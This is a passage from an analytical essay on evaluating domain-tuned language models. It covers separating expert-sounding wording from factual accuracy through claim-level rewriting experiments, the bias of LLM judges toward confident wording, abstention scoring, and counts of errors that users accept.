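| Vishwanath and colleagues, Feng and colleagues | OpenEvidence, which uses retrieval and doesn't disclose its training | No | Doctors' ratings and preferences | Behind general-purpose models in one study, ahead in the other |

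Developers who trained on checked answers or scored the model's own attempts got the clearest gains in accuracy. Models trained mainly on journal articles gained least, although Doll and colleagues did improve a model with plain medical text. The developers with the best results also worked later, often with models that reason before answering, so the training method may not explain all of the improvement.

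Results also depend on the grading method. HuatuoGPT-3-27B's lead over its base model was far larger when an LLM judge graded the answers than when a program did.

Only three of these studies measured both correctness and some aspect of style in a tuned model and its base. Gudibande and colleagues measured both most directly, but their models imitated a chatbot rather than professionals. Doll and colleagues tracked word choice, which changes with subject matter as well as tone. Jang and colleagues measured overlap with reference answers, which rises when a model learns either the right facts or the usual phrases. No study in the table changed how expert an answer sounded while keeping its claims fixed.

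### Four versions of every question's answer

A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap.

1. Give the base model and the tuned model the same questions, each with the prompt that suits it best, and keep the answers exactly as the models wrote them.
2. List every claim in each answer, including doses, dates, exceptions and expressions of doubt.
3. Have a writer who doesn't know which model produced an answer write it out twice, once in plain wording and once in expert wording. Both versions must contain every claim on the list and nothing else, at about the same length.
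4. Have other people compare both versions with the list, and repair or discard any pair in which a claim has changed.
5. Have specialists mark each claim on the list as right or wrong, without seeing the finished versions or knowing which model made the claim.
6. Show each user one randomly chosen version of an answer and record whether the user accepts it.

For example, the plain version might be "Your kidneys clear this drug slowly, so the usual dose could build up", and the expert version might be "Reduced renal clearance may lead to accumulation at standard doses". The specialists mark only the claims, so the two versions have the same accuracy by design, and any consistent difference in how users respond must come from the wording.

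The next table uses invented numbers for the share of answers that users accept.

| | Plain wording | Expert wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's claims | 60% | 68% |
| Tuned model's claims | 62% | 70% |

The content effect is the average difference between the rows, and the wording effect is the average difference between the columns:

content effect = ½ × [(62 − 60) + (70 − 68)] = 2 points

wording effect = ½ × [(68 − 60) + (70 − 62)] = 8 points

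In this example, wording affects acceptance four times as much as content does. If the bottom right figure were 80% instead of 70%, expert wording would add 18 points to acceptance of the tuned model's answers but only 8 to the base model's. An average would hide that difference, so researchers should also report the two wording effects separately. They should also fill in the table separately for right and wrong answers, since greater acceptance is only an improvement when the answer is right.

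The four cells show how expert wording can affect users, but not whether fine-tuning made the model write that way. To find out, researchers also need to test the models' original answers. Suppose users accept 61% of the base model's originals and 69% of the tuned model's. Content accounts for about two of those eight points, and the other six come from how the models write, including layout and length. If both models' originals sound equally expert, register can't explain the tuned model's advantage, however strongly users respond to expert wording.

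Marking answers claim by claim is slow, but physicians did something similar for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They broke the expected answers to 1,536 medical questions into 6,411 criteria and linked each criterion that contains a medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source. An automated grader then checked answers against the criteria. On 1,296 of these judgements, it agreed with the majority of three blinded physicians (F1 of 0.930) about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.904). Agreement was lower on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, at 0.848 and 0.801 respectively.

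Even this kind of marking can reward register. Some criteria required an answer to name a supporting source, although the prompt hadn't asked for one. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not mentioning a guideline, which is partly a matter of professional style. Specialists should score citation separately from accuracy. A list of expected points can also miss a false claim nobody anticipated, so the specialists need to mark the claims the model actually made.

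### Confident and hedged versions of 504 papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges respond to style. They took 504 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. They instructed Claude Opus 5 to write a confident and a hedged version of each paper while keeping every claim, number, citation and technical term. Six other language models then reviewed one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10.

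| LLM reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average: original | Average: confident | Average: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
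| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers preferred the confident version, between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hedged one. Most score differences were a point or less, but that can decide whether a paper is accepted. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version, compared with 2.8% for which it would have accepted only the hedged one. The reviewers also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, none of which should depend on tone.

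This looks more like a penalty for hedging than the reward for confident rhetoric that the paper describes. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, so they were much further from normal academic prose than the confident versions were. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a follow-up with three reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered every reviewer's scores, while removing emphatic words such as "clearly" made a significant difference for only one. Adding emphatic words to the hedged versions lowered their scores further.

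If LLM judges mark medical or legal answers in the same way, they will penalise a specialist model that has learned to flag uncertain answers. A developer who used the judges' preference scores to choose between versions of the model could then train that behaviour out of it.

The researchers also compared versions that resembled native and non-native English writing, and found no significant preference. To check that the test could detect a preference, they repeated it on 126 papers and told the reviewers to put substantial weight on style. Four of the six reviewers then significantly preferred the native-like version, GPT-5.5 by almost seven to one. A test of expert register could include a similar check, because without one a null result may only mean that the rewriting was too subtle.

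Comparing a judge with humans won't necessarily reveal such a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest bias toward confident wording, yet its scores for the original papers were closer to the human average than individual reviewers' scores were. People may share some of these biases. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human academics rate the same research lower when the English seems non-native. Laypeople have also rated tidy chatbot answers of doubtful accuracy at least as highly as doctors' untidy answers. A panel of human judges therefore can't replace checking whether the claims are correct.

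### When rewriting changes more than the wording

Changing how certain a sentence sounds can change what it claims. *Style over Substance?* demonstrates its method on passages from its own text. One original sentence says that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", and the confident version says that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a finding. Elsewhere, a framework that alters style "while preserving" content becomes one that does so "while seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably give a lower score to a method that only seeks to preserve content. If similar shifts occurred in the 504 papers, part of the preference for confident versions was a response to content.

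Their automatic checks could easily have missed this. Every set of rewrites scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but such scores are too coarse to catch one altered verb. Ha and colleagues similarly found that reversing the evidence in medical conclusions hardly changed a similarity score. A stricter check of the rewrites for factual consistency gave the hedged papers 0.895, and removing hedging and emphatic expressions from the comparison raised this to 0.935. People should therefore check the claims one at a time. In medicine, "this may be a stroke" and "this is a stroke" are different claims, so the four-cell test should keep every hedge constant and a separate experiment should test confidence.

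Plain wording can lose distinctions, as when "avoid NSAIDs" becomes "avoid painkillers", which wrongly rules out paracetamol. A language model doing the rewriting may also silently correct a wrong dose, removing the error the researchers wanted to test. Rewriting can itself affect scores, too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored even the confident rewrites below the original papers, so it would be unfair to compare one model's rewritten answers with another's untouched ones.

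Telling each model to answer "as an expert" wouldn't work as a substitute for the rewriting, as Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They collected 13 style words that researchers often use in chatbot prompts, such as "expert", "friendly" and "professional". Eight models answered the same messages with and without each instruction, at about the same length, and a language model judged which answer in each pair had more of each quality.

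Asking for one style usually changed others. In comparisons with neutral answers, an instruction shifted the result for a quality it hadn't mentioned by an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to be friendly, its answers seemed more professional than its neutral ones in only 37.6% of comparisons. Gemma 4 E4B's "expert" answers used more technical vocabulary, but they also added mechanisms, alternatives, unusual cases and practical details, which made them seem less efficient. Some of these additions may have been useful and others wrong, but either kind would mean the experiment no longer tested wording alone.

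For each model in each of two kinds of conversation, Cho and colleagues tried to correct one unwanted change by naming the affected quality in the prompt. This succeeded in 14 of 16 cases but weakened the intended style by 13.5 points on average. A writer with a fixed list of claims has less freedom to add content than a model answering from scratch. But the expert version could still come out less clear or less friendly than the plain one, and a researcher could then mistake the effect of muddled writing for an effect of expertise. Raters should therefore also score both versions for clarity and friendliness.

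### Unseen questions, confidence and refusals

The accuracy half of the test needs questions that appear in neither model's training data. He and colleagues used financial documents published after February 2025, later than the training data of every model they tested. For a specialist model, the questions must also be newer than the fine-tuning data, which may be more recent than the base model's training data. This protection is temporary because developers can train later models on a published test.

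Shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions helps show how stable a model's answers are. Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's accuracy on one small medical test varied by 11 percentage points when they changed the order of the options, and by only 2 when they repeated the test in the same order. A tuned model could gain several points on such a test merely by becoming less sensitive to the order.

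Researchers should measure the calibration of both the models and their users. They should record each model's internal probabilities and stated confidence from its original answers, since a rewrite contains another writer's words. They should then ask users how likely the plain and expert versions of each answer are to be right. If 70% of the answers are right, and users estimate 72% for the plain versions and 85% for the expert ones, the expert wording has made users overconfident without changing the model's own calibration.

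Both models should also be free to decline a question. A simple score gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer:

score = right answers − c × wrong answers

If the penalty for a wrong answer is c, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 4, for example, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

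The penalty can change which model wins. The model that Gekhman and his co-authors trained to say "I don't know" got about 36% of questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the version without that training. Ordinary accuracy favours the second model. The scores are equal when

43 − 57c = 36 − 22c, so c = 0.2

The model that can decline is therefore better whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the benefit from a right one. Researchers should set the penalty for wrong answers before they see the results, so that they can't choose one that favours their own model.

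### Preference scores adjusted for length and style

Many developers will go on using preference tests, which are cheaper than marking claims. They can at least adjust the results. The usual approach fits a statistical model to a large number of comparisons:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + b₁ × difference in length + b₂ × difference in formatting

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The fitted b₁ and b₂ measure how much judges favour longer or more heavily formatted answers, and the strengths measure the preference that remains after adjusting for length and formatting.

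In an invented example, a tuned model wins 60% of its comparisons with its base model, which is log odds of 0.41. The tuned model's answers are 100 words longer, and in the fitted model 100 extra words add 0.30 to the log odds. Length therefore accounts for most of the apparent improvement, and the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

Criteria-based marking has a similar problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured this by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. Scores rose by about 0.058, on a 0-to-1 scale, per 1,000 extra characters. After the researchers adjusted the scores of all ten models in their benchmark for length, the ranking on questions based on real laboratory reports stayed the same, with OpenEvidence first. On shorter, standardised cases, Kimi-K3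 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place.

Such adjustments can also remove too much. The models that gave detailed answers included more medical content as well as more words, and the adjustment doesn't separate the two. Expert register is even harder to adjust for. If a tuned model always sounds more expert than its base model, a statistical model can't separate a preference for that tone from a preference for the tuned model's content, because the two always occur together. Rewriting solves this by putting the tuned model's claims in plain wording and the base model's claims in expert wording.

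### Counting the errors that users accept

A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it. A useful measure is therefore the number of accepted errors:

accepted errors = number of answers × error rate × share of wrong answers that users accept

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Each model answers 100 questions.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 28 |
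| Share of wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Accepted errors | 12 | 16.8 |
| Right answers | 70 | 72 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Accepted right answers | 49 | 61.2 |

The tuned model is more accurate, but users accept 4.8 more errors from it than from the base model. At the higher acceptance rate, it would have to make only 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors for users to accept the same number from both models. That is 10 fewer errors than the base model makes, and the tuned model makes only 2 fewer.

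A change of wording may not be enough to raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 40% to 60%. But a rise to about 43% would cancel the gain in accuracy, because users would then accept 12 of the 28 wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by about 5 points, which would be more than enough to cancel the gain.

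The change in accepted errors has two parts. At the old acceptance rate, making two fewer errors removes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 accepted errors. The higher acceptance rate then adds 28 × 0.2 = 5.6. The four-cell test would show what causes that increase. If users accept far fewer of the tuned model's errors in plain wording, the expert register is the cause and a plainer style would help. If they accept nearly as many, the errors themselves are harder to notice, and changing the style wouldn't help. The model may now get a dose slightly wrong instead of absurdly wrong, for example.

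Greater acceptance also has a benefit, because users of the tuned model act on 12.2 more right answers. Suppose each accepted right answer is worth one point, each accepted error costs c points, and a rejected answer counts for nothing. The two models are then equally useful when

49 − 12c = 61.2 − 16.8c, so c ≈ 2.5

The base model is better if acting on an error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as acting on a right answer does good. That could easily be true of drug doses, but the tuned model might be better for background reading. The result depends heavily on users accepting more of the right answers. If they still accepted only 70% of them, the tuned model would gain just 1.4 accepted right answers, and the base model would be better whenever the harm ratio c was above about 0.3. The value of a rejected answer also varies in practice, since a patient who distrusts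 a chatbot may ask a pharmacist or do nothing.

Changes in acceptance can be much easier to detect than changes in accuracy. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, a study would need about 8,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 30% to 28%. It would need only about 95 independent judgements of wrong answers per model for the same chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 60%.
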